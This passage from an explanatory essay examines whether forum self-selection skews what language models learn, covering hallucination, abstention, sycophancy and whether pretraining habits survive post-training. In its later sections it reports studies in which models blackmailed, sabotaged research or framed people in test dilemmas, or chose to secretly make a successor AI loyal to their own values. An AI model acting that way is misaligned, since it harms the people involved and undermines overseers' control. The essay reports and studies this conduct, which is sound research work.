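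Some simulated forum users are more toxic than the real ones. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), a simulation of Voat, a forum similar to Reddit, was more toxic overall than the original because of the posts that opened threads, though its replies were less toxic than Voat's. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that nearly all of its models, when given a user's old posts, usually wrote replies that were more toxic than that user's typical post. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), even models without the usual safety restrictions failed to reproduce which political groups were toxic to whom. The toxicity of a simulated forum thus depends heavily on the prompt and on post-training, so it is a poor guide to what a model learned from forum replies.

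Tests of stance in pretrained models are more informative. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured models' positions on politicians' social media posts. Three pretrained models gave neutral responses 0%, 3.1% and 5.1% of the time, compared with 11.4%, 22.1% and 16.2% for their post-trained versions. Pretrained models would rarely be neutral if people without strong opinions rarely posted, but they might also be bad at using a "neutral" option. The test also had no sample of ordinary readers for comparison.

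Pretrained models also have a more general tendency to defer to claims in the prompt. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found this in all the pretrained models tested, but dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent until post-training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, 2026) likewise found that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is usually well established before the last stages of post-training. Forum users who reply mainly when they agree could contribute to this deference, but so could any text in which a claim is stated and then taken for granted.

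### Whose opinions models express

Models' political opinions offer another way to distinguish people who write from the wider public, since surveys include people who might never post. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, they had a survey of at least 1,500 Americans, 30 answers from each of eight models, and documents on the subject from five large training corpora. They used a model to rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision.

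Two versions of OLMo, a model with a public training corpus, followed that corpus fairly closely, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 across the cases. Most of the models, including both versions of OLMo, showed no significant correlation with public opinion. Llama 3 70B was one exception, but the researchers couldn't tell whether its answers were closer to its corpus or to the views of Democrats. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a stronger correlation, 0.88, between the stances in training data and those of models, but across only eight policy issues.

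This is the clearest evidence that a model can reflect its training text rather than public opinion when the two differ. But the documents were general text, including professional writing, so their slant could come from who gets published, who is online or which text developers keep. The result does not show that forum readers who stayed silent held different views from those who replied.

Models can also misrepresent the public for a reason other than who wrote the training text. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), Li, Li and Qiu found that GPT-4 and several Llama models gave much more uniform answers about abortion and immigration than Americans did in a 2020 survey. They consider two explanations: the training text may come from a biased sample of people, or training may reward a model for giving the most common answer.

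The washing machine thread illustrates the second explanation. A model that gave the three answers in the same proportions as the thread would match a randomly chosen replier 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A model that always recommended a repair would match 60% of the time, so training that rewarded only matches would eliminate the other two answers.

Pretraining, by contrast, rewards a model for matching the proportions in its training data, so the explanation fits better with post-training, or with a chatbot set up to give only its most likely answer. *SimBench* (2025) found a difference in this direction, with pretrained models predicting people's answers more accurately on questions that divided them and post-trained models doing better where most people agreed. A chatbot could therefore fail to reproduce the 10% of replies that express uncertainty even if every reader of the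 thread had posted.

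## Do models rarely say "I don't know" because people who do not know stay silent?

Self-selection could make admissions of ignorance rare in a model's training text. People who can't answer a question have little reason to post, since saying so doesn't help the person who asked. In the invented thread with 1,000 readers, 60% didn't know the answer, but only about 3% of the replies were admissions of this. A pretraining corpus therefore contains many questions followed by an answer and few followed by "I don't know". A model that imitates this text learns to answer questions even when it can't answer them well.

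The argument holds even if every reply is correct, because a model trained only on correct answers would still learn to answer rather than say "I don't know." It also applies to writing outside forums. Someone who is writing an article and doesn't know a date usually looks it up or leaves it out, so the finished text doesn't show that the writer didn't know it.

If the argument is right, it helps explain why chatbots rarely say they don't know. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer, as Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*.

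The argument is common in online discussions of chatbots, but researchers seem to have seldom made it in print. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss and reject the closest published version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It is the "natural conjecture" that models would mostly stop hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods, if developers removed errors from the corpus and included replies that decline to answer. The paper updates *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in 2025, when three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

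### How often do people write that they don't know?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many replies on question-and-answer sites say "I don't know", so it is hard to check how rare such replies are. Counting unanswered questions would not show how often people stay silent because they don't know the answer, since questions also go unanswered when nobody cares or nobody sees them. Filters that favour top-voted or longer replies could also make "I don't know" replies scarce.

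People admit ignorance fairly often when someone asks them a question and lets them decline. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which participants declined to answer 44% of the time. When participants could see AI advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, the figure fell to 3%. The questions were not a sample of what people ask on forums, so the 44% can't be used to estimate how often forum users stay silent because they don't know the answer. If AI advice has the same effect on people who post online, future corpora may contain even fewer admissions of ignorance.

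Ulmer and colleagues counted phrases expressing certainty or doubt, such as "certainly" and "maybe", in news articles, books, research papers and Reddit comments. The mix varied considerably by type of text. They then asked six commercial models questions on various academic subjects and compared the phrases in the answers with those in the texts. The rankings agreed moderately, with a Kendall's tau between 0.33 and 0.53 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). The researchers don't know whether the models had trained on these texts, and some agreement is inevitable because "maybe" is common almost everywhere. Counting phrases also doesn't show how often someone answers a question by admitting ignorance.

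### Do models express doubt when they lack the answer?

A corpus can contain many statements of ignorance without teaching a model when to make them. Chen and colleagues trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese, the literary language that Chinese writers used until the early 20th century. In these texts, an official addressing a ruler may open with a phrase meaning "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The researchers compared this model with four sizes of the English-language GPT-2 and three Japanese models. None of the eight models had post-training.

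They first measured each model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words in a text, on sentences about real and invented history. In one invented sentence, the Han dynasty envoy Zhang Qian returns from India and presents the emperor with the art of flying. The Classical Chinese model's perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, and five of the other seven models also had higher perplexity for invented events.

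The models didn't express this difference in words. When asked direct factual questions, the GPT-2 models used phrases of doubt in about 4% of their replies, whether or not the subject was familiar. The Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, used them in less than 1%. The Classical Chinese model used them more often for familiar subjects (8.3%) than for unfamiliar ones (3.5%), apparently because familiar questions resembled the courtly exchanges in its training text. Given the start of a sentence about the population of Mars, the largest GPT-2 model put the figure at 6.6 billion.

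These results support one part of the silence argument, that models copy how often people express doubt. They also suggest that adding more admissions of ignorance would help little unless they appeared where an answer was missing. But the evidence is limited. The largest model had about 1.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, and the test used only 30 questions for GPT-2 and ten for the Japanese models. Perplexity also measures how surprising the sentence is, not whether the model has the answer to a question.

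Larger, post-trained models also express more or less doubt depending on the social setting. Ulmer and colleagues asked six models the same 250 trivia questions in different role-plays. In a neutral setting, the models often expressed no uncertainty. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed some.

How capable the people in the training text seem may also matter. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared models trained further on the reactions of a speaker who seemed incapable with models trained further on those of a speaker who seemed capable. The first group favoured an "I don't know" option more, by about 7 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. If people who doubt their own ability seldom post, a pretrained model may be less likely to answer "I don't know". However, the experiment used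 concentrated training on one kind of speaker, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a corpus with millions of writers.

### Can a pretrained model use what it registers?

An example from a larger model suggests that Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model needs explicit training before it can say that it doesn't know. In the forum post *Why do LLMs hallucinate*, the researcher Nina Panickssery asked the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3 who would be president of Russia in 2080, and it named Sergei Ivanov. The post-trained version said that it didn't know. When the prompt suggested that the text came from a system that doesn't hallucinate, the pretrained version sometimes said so too, while still naming a president for 2018.

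The pretrained Llama 3 therefore had the information it needed to abstain, but by default it continued the text as if the answer were known. This fits the silence argument, since documents that name a president are presumably much more common than documents that decline to. However, a model can tell from the date alone that a question about 2080 is unanswerable, which is easier than detecting that it lacks a fact people know.

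Further training can help with these harder cases. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) first estimates how well a pretrained model knows the answer to each question in a training set. It then adds an "I don't know" marker to the examples the model doesn't know at all and trains the model on the modified set. The trained model used the marker fairly precisely and gave only modestly fewer correct answers.

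In this method, the admissions of ignorance match the model's own gaps, whereas replies from forum readers who now stay silent would reflect what those readers don't know. If thousands of people truthfully posted that they don't know the capital of Burkina Faso, a model would learn to say that it didn't know either, even if it had read the answer hundreds of times. Such replies would be useful only to the extent that the model also can't answer the questions that people can't answer.

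### Why pretraining produces errors even from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues explain models' false answers without mentioning who stays silent. They prove that a model trained on a corpus with no errors, even one with many abstentions, will still make some kinds of error.

The proof compares writing a response with the easier task of recognising a valid one. It divides all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. In the recognition test, half the responses come from the corpus, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to sort them by counting a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

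This sorting can fail in two ways. First, the model may give an error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model would write that error more than twice as often as it appears there. Second, the model may give a valid response a probability of 1/|E| or less. For this case the proof relies on calibration, meaning here that the total probability the model gives to its low-probability responses matches how often those responses occur in the corpus. If many responses in the corpus fall into this group, the model must give the group a lot of probability. The few valid responses in the group can receive only a little of it, so most goes to errors.

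Together, the two cases give

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the corpus better by rescaling its probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces measurements from GPT-4 that fit this. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred responses.

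Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the corpus never mentions, and replies to such questions in the corpus always give a date. The corpus has no evidence favouring any date, so the model gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so the sorting rule classifies every date as an error and misclassifies the valid half of the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 99%, and a model that picks dates at random is indeed wrong 364 times in 365. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict the corpus very badly.

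A developer can estimate how many facts a corpus leaves out, without being able to list them, by counting the facts that appear only once. Alan Turing devised this method to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

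### Would more admissions of ignorance help?

The two explanations are compatible up to a point. In Kalai and colleagues' formula, the proportion of one-off facts is

(questions answered exactly once) / (all training examples, including abstentions)

so people who post "I don't know" do change the result. Suppose a very large corpus contains only replies that give a birthday, and 20% of them are the only reply about that person. Now add four replies of "I don't know" for every reply that gives a date. One-off birthdays fall to 4% of the examples, and the minimum error rate falls from about 20% to about 4%.

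However, a model that matched the new corpus would give a date only 20% of the time. If at least 4% of all its replies are wrong, at least a fifth of the dates it gives are wrong, as before. The extra replies would make the model answer less often without making its answers more reliable. In this simplified setting, one-off facts, not the silence of people who do not know, affect how often its attempted answers are wrong.

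The explanations imply different remedies. If models rarely say "I don't know" mainly because few people write it online, training on a corpus that included the silent readers' replies would fix most of the problem. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the model would still invent dates for people it had barely read about, though less often.

### Tests that reward guessing

Pretraining can't fully explain why chatbots still guess, because developers try to reduce hallucination in post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, a model with probability p of being right gains by answering only when

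p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes it worth answering only above 50% confidence. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a reasonable answer that contained falsehoods.

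Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, first with no instructions about scoring and then with a statement that encouraged guessing.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, encouraged to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
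| o4-mini, encouraged to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. A short instruction cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63% to 1.5%, so the pretraining corpus can't have fixed how often the model abstains, which is a problem for a simple version of the silence argument.

The researchers also had four leading models answer every question twice and abstain if their answers were inconsistent. This simple remedy reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who chose between methods by accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rules, the remedy improved the scores, even when the rules carried no penalty and the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer.

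This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but weaker evidence that the tests caused existing models to guess, because the researchers did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Human raters may also push models towards confidence. Ulmer and colleagues describe earlier research in which reward models, which learn from people's ratings of responses, scored hedged statements lower than plain ones.

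### How often do current models abstain?

Abstention rates now vary widely between models. The SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues collected in February 2026 imply the following rates when the question included no information about scoring. The last two columns are calculated from the difference between each model's accuracy and its score with one point deducted per error, so they could be off by a point or so.

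| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% |

All four models still guessed too often when told that they would lose three or nine points for a wrong answer. Each scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

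Newer models have replaced these four. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%, so they almost always avoid giving a wrong answer when they can't give the right one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

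A model can answer most questions correctly and still guess often. An earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model answered about 24% of questions wrong and abstained or was partly right on only about 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

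A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. In the same earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions. According to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

The companies keep their training data secret, but all of these models probably learned from much of the same public web text. If so, the shortage of "I don't know" in that text can't account for the differences between them. It could still affect how each model behaves before post-training changes it.

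### Which results would favour each explanation?

Researchers could test the silence argument by training two identical models on the same forum threads, with the second also trained on replies from readers who had stayed silent until paid to answer. If silence is the main cause of false answers, the second model should abstain more on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and a larger share of its answers should be correct. If Kalai and colleagues are right, it should abstain more but be wrong about as often when it answers questions on rarely mentioned facts. A third model could be trained with the same number of "I don't know" replies attached to random questions. If it did as well as the second, the benefit would come from the phrase being common, regardless of which questions people had failed to answer.

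To test whether scoring is the main reason models guess, developers could post-train several copies of one pretrained model with different penalties for wrong answers. If it is, the copies with high penalties should abstain far more often on unfamiliar questions, even though all the copies were trained on the same replies. If the high-penalty copies still guess, habits learned from the corpus are a more likely cause, provided that the models can identify which questions they are likely to get wrong.

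## Do habits learned in pretraining survive later training?

The practical effect of the skew in forum replies depends largely on post-training. Most people use assistants that developers have trained further, not the pretrained model itself, so a habit that this training erases has little effect on them. If forum replies make a pretrained model blunt but every assistant built from it is polite, the bluntness mainly affects researchers who use pretrained models to simulate people.

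Some habits clearly don't survive. Assistants asked to write as forum users strike readers as too polite, and assistants probably trained on much the same web text differ greatly in how often they say they don't know something. To find out which habits do survive, researchers have trained models that differ only in part of their pretraining data and then given them all the same post-training.

### Changing what models read about AI

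Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built four models from scratch to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on at least 550 billion tokens, nearly all from ordinary web text. One was trained on the unfiltered corpus. For another, the researchers filtered out material about AI, which removed about 9% of the corpus, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. For the last two, they added synthetic documents to the unfiltered corpus, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

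Each of the test's 4,174 short scenarios had two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in the 2,671 scenarios that were similar to situations covered in the synthetic documents.

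All four models then went through the same post-training. They learned to imitate 2.15 million example conversations, then trained on 270,000 pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely.

| What the model read | Pretrained | Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant | Post-trained, also told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
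| Web text without material about AI | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 12% | 9% |

Much of what the models learned in pretraining survived post-training. Before post-training, synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the share of misaligned responses by 36 percentage points compared with ordinary web text. Afterwards, with a similar prompt, the difference was still 29 points. The difference also appeared in the other 1,503 scenarios, which the documents did not cover. Removing the natural discussion of AI had a smaller effect, which shrank after post-training from 14 points to 10, or to 6 when the prompt asked for good behaviour.

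The model that read about badly behaved AIs was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it was better than the model that read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of early exposure to bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added similar documents only near the end of pretraining, the effect persisted, and the post-trained models chose the misaligned action 47% or 48% of the time. Post-training could therefore preserve, remove or even reverse the effect of a skew in the corpus.

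These results are tentative because the researchers could afford only one training run per recipe, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The model trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to pick an option because of its position. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, because the researchers presented the options in both orders, so some of this model's apparent misalignment may be confusion. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. Post-training aimed at those two behaviours might have reduced the difference further.

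Tice and colleagues also tested the models' personality, which is closer to the habits of forum repliers than decisions about successor models are. On a multiple-choice test, the pretrained models differed little on broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, but they did differ on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Post-training removed most of the differences on these three traits. However, the added documents weren't about personality, so this is a weak test of whether a model would keep a manner of replying it learned from millions of threads.

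### Choosing among characters

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues could explain why some habits survive. In this account, post-training refines one of the characters, or personas, that a language model learned in pretraining. After pretraining alone, the assistant in a conversation could turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example serves as evidence, making characters who would have given the example's answer more likely and others less likely.

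This works like Bayes's rule. If z is a character and D is the set of post-training examples, then

P(z | D) ∝ P(z) × P(D | z)

where P(z) is how likely the character was after pretraining. One odd result that the theory explains is that a model trained to use archaic names for birds may go on to claim that the United States has 38 states. The examples mention no states, but someone who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century.

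For self-selection, the important term is P(z). The available characters are mostly people who write and the characters they invent or describe. On a forum, P(z) becomes P(z | R = 1), the mix of people who reply. No study has tested this extension of the theory, but we can work out its predictions.

Take the earlier example, in which half the readers are confident and half hesitant, but nine replies in ten come from confident people. Suppose post-training includes five independent conversations, each of which a hesitant character is three times as likely to produce as a confident one. These conversations multiply the odds in favour of the hesitant character by 3⁵, or 243. A model trained on the replies starts with odds of 1 to 9 for the hesitant character and ends with odds of 27 to 1. If the corpus had represented all the readers, the odds would have started even and ended at 243 to 1. The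 skew hardly matters here, because the assistant is almost certainly hesitant in both cases.

Now suppose both characters would have given the same answers in all the post-training conversations, perhaps because the conversations are all about arithmetic. The odds don't change, so the assistant is still nine times as likely to be confident as hesitant. On this account, post-training overrides the skew only in traits that its examples reveal.

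Self-selection could also affect which other traits change when developers train for a particular one. In the earlier thread where experts and bad-tempered people were keenest to reply, about 47% of all replies came from people in a bad mood, but only 20% of the experts' replies did. Post-training that rewarded expertise would therefore also make the assistant better-tempered, even if no example concerned manners. Expertise and mood were unrelated among all the readers, so the same post-training would not have affected temper if the model had learned from all of them. This false association is useful, but a different one in another corpus might make a knowledgeable assistant arrogant.

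The theory may be incomplete. Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat post-training purely as Bayesian updating. They cite research in which small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch during later training. They also expect that much more post-training could make assistants less like any character in the corpus, although they had not noticed this as post-training grew during 2025.

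Forum repliers may not be the main source of the assistant's character. Marks and colleagues describe research that compared models' internal representations of the assistant with those of other characters, and found that the assistant was close to helpful professionals. If a model bases the assistant on people like consultants and teachers, the temper of people who argue under news stories may have little influence on it.

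### Character traits inside the model

The theory predicts that character traits exist inside a model before post-training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these traits in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers had published copies saved at many points during training.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that is linked to a character trait. To find the one for evil, the researchers had the model write about a character who means harm and about a harmless one. They then subtracted the average activations:

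v = (average while writing as the evil character) − (average while writing as the harmless one)

If the direction v controls how evil the model's text is, adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes something else should make that text more evil. The researchers ran this test for evil, and the equivalent tests for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, at 17 points during pretraining.

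Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Traits developed at different speeds. Evil was close to its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour was barely controllable by the end of pretraining. The early directions differed considerably from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction), but they still worked on the fully post-trained model. The pattern was broadly the same in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on a different corpus.

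Post-training therefore seems to leave these traits in the model, but traits that researchers can switch on artificially may not appear in ordinary use. Post-training also made the traits harder to bring out. Adding the impoliteness vector had less effect after the model had learned from example conversations. For evil and sycophancy, the effect dropped in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning then made only a small further difference.

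The method can't detect the kind of change that self-selection would cause. A model could learn the difference between hostile and polite writing whether 10% or 25% of the replies in its training corpus were hostile. Models trained on these two corpora might have nearly the same persona vector but activate it at different rates.

### Giving a model its values from the start

If the assistant has to come from characters in the corpus, developers could write the character they want into it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents in a corpus, and these comments made up only 0.55% of the training text. Another model wrote the comments, which judge the preceding text by a constitution, a written statement of values. Each comment follows a marker that later opens the assistant's turn in conversations.

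The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They included the comments throughout pretraining for some models, only at the end for others, and not at all for the rest. They then gave every model the same post-training.

Models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution most closely. They also behaved better in moral dilemmas that their training had not targeted. Compared with models trained on the comments only at the end, they chose the risky option about 4 percentage points less often at the smaller scale and 19 points less often at the larger scale. Two scales are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no sign that pretraining matters less as models grow. Late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a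 model's safety training.

This partly conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that late additions worked nearly as well as early ones. When the prompt did not mention that the model was an AI, documents about well-behaved AIs in the last 1% of training brought the misaligned share after post-training down to about 15%, compared with 13% for documents spread throughout. The two experiments used different texts and tests, so it isn't clear which result would apply to forum replies. Forum replies usually appear throughout a corpus, so they are more like the early additions.

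The improvement on the dilemmas appeared when the assistant's answers in the post-training conversations were in the same voice as the comments in the corpus, but not when they were ordinary answers from existing datasets. Minder and colleagues call the link between the assistant and the earlier character "persona binding".

The need for this link could protect assistants from many forum habits, because developers don't usually write post-training conversations in the voice of someone arguing on Reddit. But the conversations do resemble question-and-answer threads in that someone asks a question and someone else immediately answers it. The habit of always answering may therefore carry over more easily than bluntness does, though this is a guess, since the experiment included neither habit.

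The assistant learned some values from pretraining alone. For each of five articles of the constitution, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited it. On average, the model trained on comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while a model trained without the comments never cited it.

Habits from post-training can be fragile too. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished assistants further on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. The models' values also weakened, but the models that had seen the comments from the start kept their advantage. Mixing in some of the original safety data, equal to 5% of the chemistry examples, largely reversed the damage. The researchers did not test whether the advantage survives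 reinforcement learning, which developers of the largest models now use heavily.

### How far post-training can change behaviour

Post-training can nearly eliminate a habit that developers know about. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. In 22% of tests using fictional workplace dilemmas, it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

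The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the conversations also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These worked equally well with about a 28th as much text.

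Results like these suggest that pretraining doesn't permanently set an assistant's dispositions. Developers also pay close attention to tone and honesty in ordinary conversations, so they probably correct much of the rudeness and overconfidence that a model learns from forums, even if they never think about who wrote the replies.

However, the change may be narrow. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits of other situations, whereas training on advice did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

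Kutasov and colleagues believe that where post-training leaves gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, while the dilemmas required it to act on its own using software tools. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its good behaviour were partly tied to the name.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a pretrained model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before training it on general example conversations. The model then misbehaved less, even though the stories did not target the situations in the test. With a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, similar improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. The results show that text in the style of a pretraining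 corpus can affect behaviour where post-training has gaps. They don't prove the researchers' suspicion that the original misbehaviour came from science fiction.

Earlier training documents can also change what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have, then on example conversations. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from the same conversations. A skew in the pretraining corpus might likewise affect which lesson a model learns from an example that fits several.

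In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Blender, the much older chatbot, may be a similar case, since it was polite but readily agreed with offensive comments.

If a skew from forum replies survives in current assistants, it is therefore most likely to show in situations developers have seldom covered. An assistant might be polite and careful in a chat about politics, but go along with a hostile remark in a long document while doing another task.

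### Changing who replies

In all of these experiments, researchers changed what the text said. They added documents about AI, first-person comments and stories, or removed a subject altogether, but did not vary who chose to reply.

The added texts were concentrated and consistent. In the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote about well-behaved AIs, the AI always chose well. Self-selection usually changes proportions instead, as when the share of blunt replies rises from 50% to 74% in the example of the confident and hesitant readers. It also affects a huge number of threads on every subject. Its weaker signal might be easier for post-training to override, but might also be harder to remove completely because it appears throughout the corpus.

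The experiment suggested earlier for admissions of ignorance could help distinguish between these possibilities. Two models would be trained, only one of them also on replies from people who usually read without replying, and both would then get the same post-training. If the models differed before post-training but not afterwards, even in situations unlike the post-training examples, the skew would matter little to people who use assistants.

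## How could the skew be detected?

Training two models, one of them on replies from people who normally stay silent, would be expensive, so researchers could first check whether a set of forum replies is skewed. Survey researchers have several ways to check for nonresponse bias, and most have some counterpart on a forum. But each needs either information from outside the replies or an assumption about the people who stayed silent.

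### Why the replies alone are not enough

In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (2008), Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues prove that observed data can never settle whether silence is missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR). For any MNAR model, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. On a forum, the probability that a reader has answer y in mind and stays silent is

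P(y, R = 0 | x) = P(R = 0 | x) × p(y | x, R = 0)

A site that counts its readers can measure the first factor on the right. Nobody observes the second, the mix of answers among silent readers. A statistician can therefore replace it with the mix among repliers, as missing at random (MAR) requires, without changing how well the model fits the observed data.

The two crowds that could have written the washing machine thread are such a pair. In crowd B, 276 of the 960 silent readers would recommend a repair, 188 would buy a new machine and 496 aren't sure. If we split these 960 people 60%, 30% and 10%, like the forty replies, we get 576, 288 and 96, which is exactly crowd A.

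Researchers can sometimes disprove that data are MAR, but they can never prove it. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), one common version of MAR is testable when at least two variables have missing values. Suppose the same people read two threads, one about washing machines and one about dishwashers. If replying doesn't depend on people's answers, people who replied to the first thread should have given the same mix of answers there whether or not they also replied to the second. If those who wrote "not sure" in the first thread hardly ever replied to the second, while others often did, MAR is false. But the test leaves out everyone who replied to neither thread, and it works only if the researcher knows who read both.

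Another option is to find a variable that is similar to the missing answer and known for everybody. Bailey (2022), in *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, calls this a "modest test" and notes that pollsters have searched for such variables for generations. Votes may be the nearest thing on a forum, since some people who never write still upvote comments, although voters select themselves too.

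### Early and late repliers

Survey organisations usually contact people more than once, so they can compare those who answer straight away with those who answer only after a reminder. If the late group differs from the early group, people who never answer may differ even more. A common way to estimate the bias is to assume that people who never answer are like the late group.

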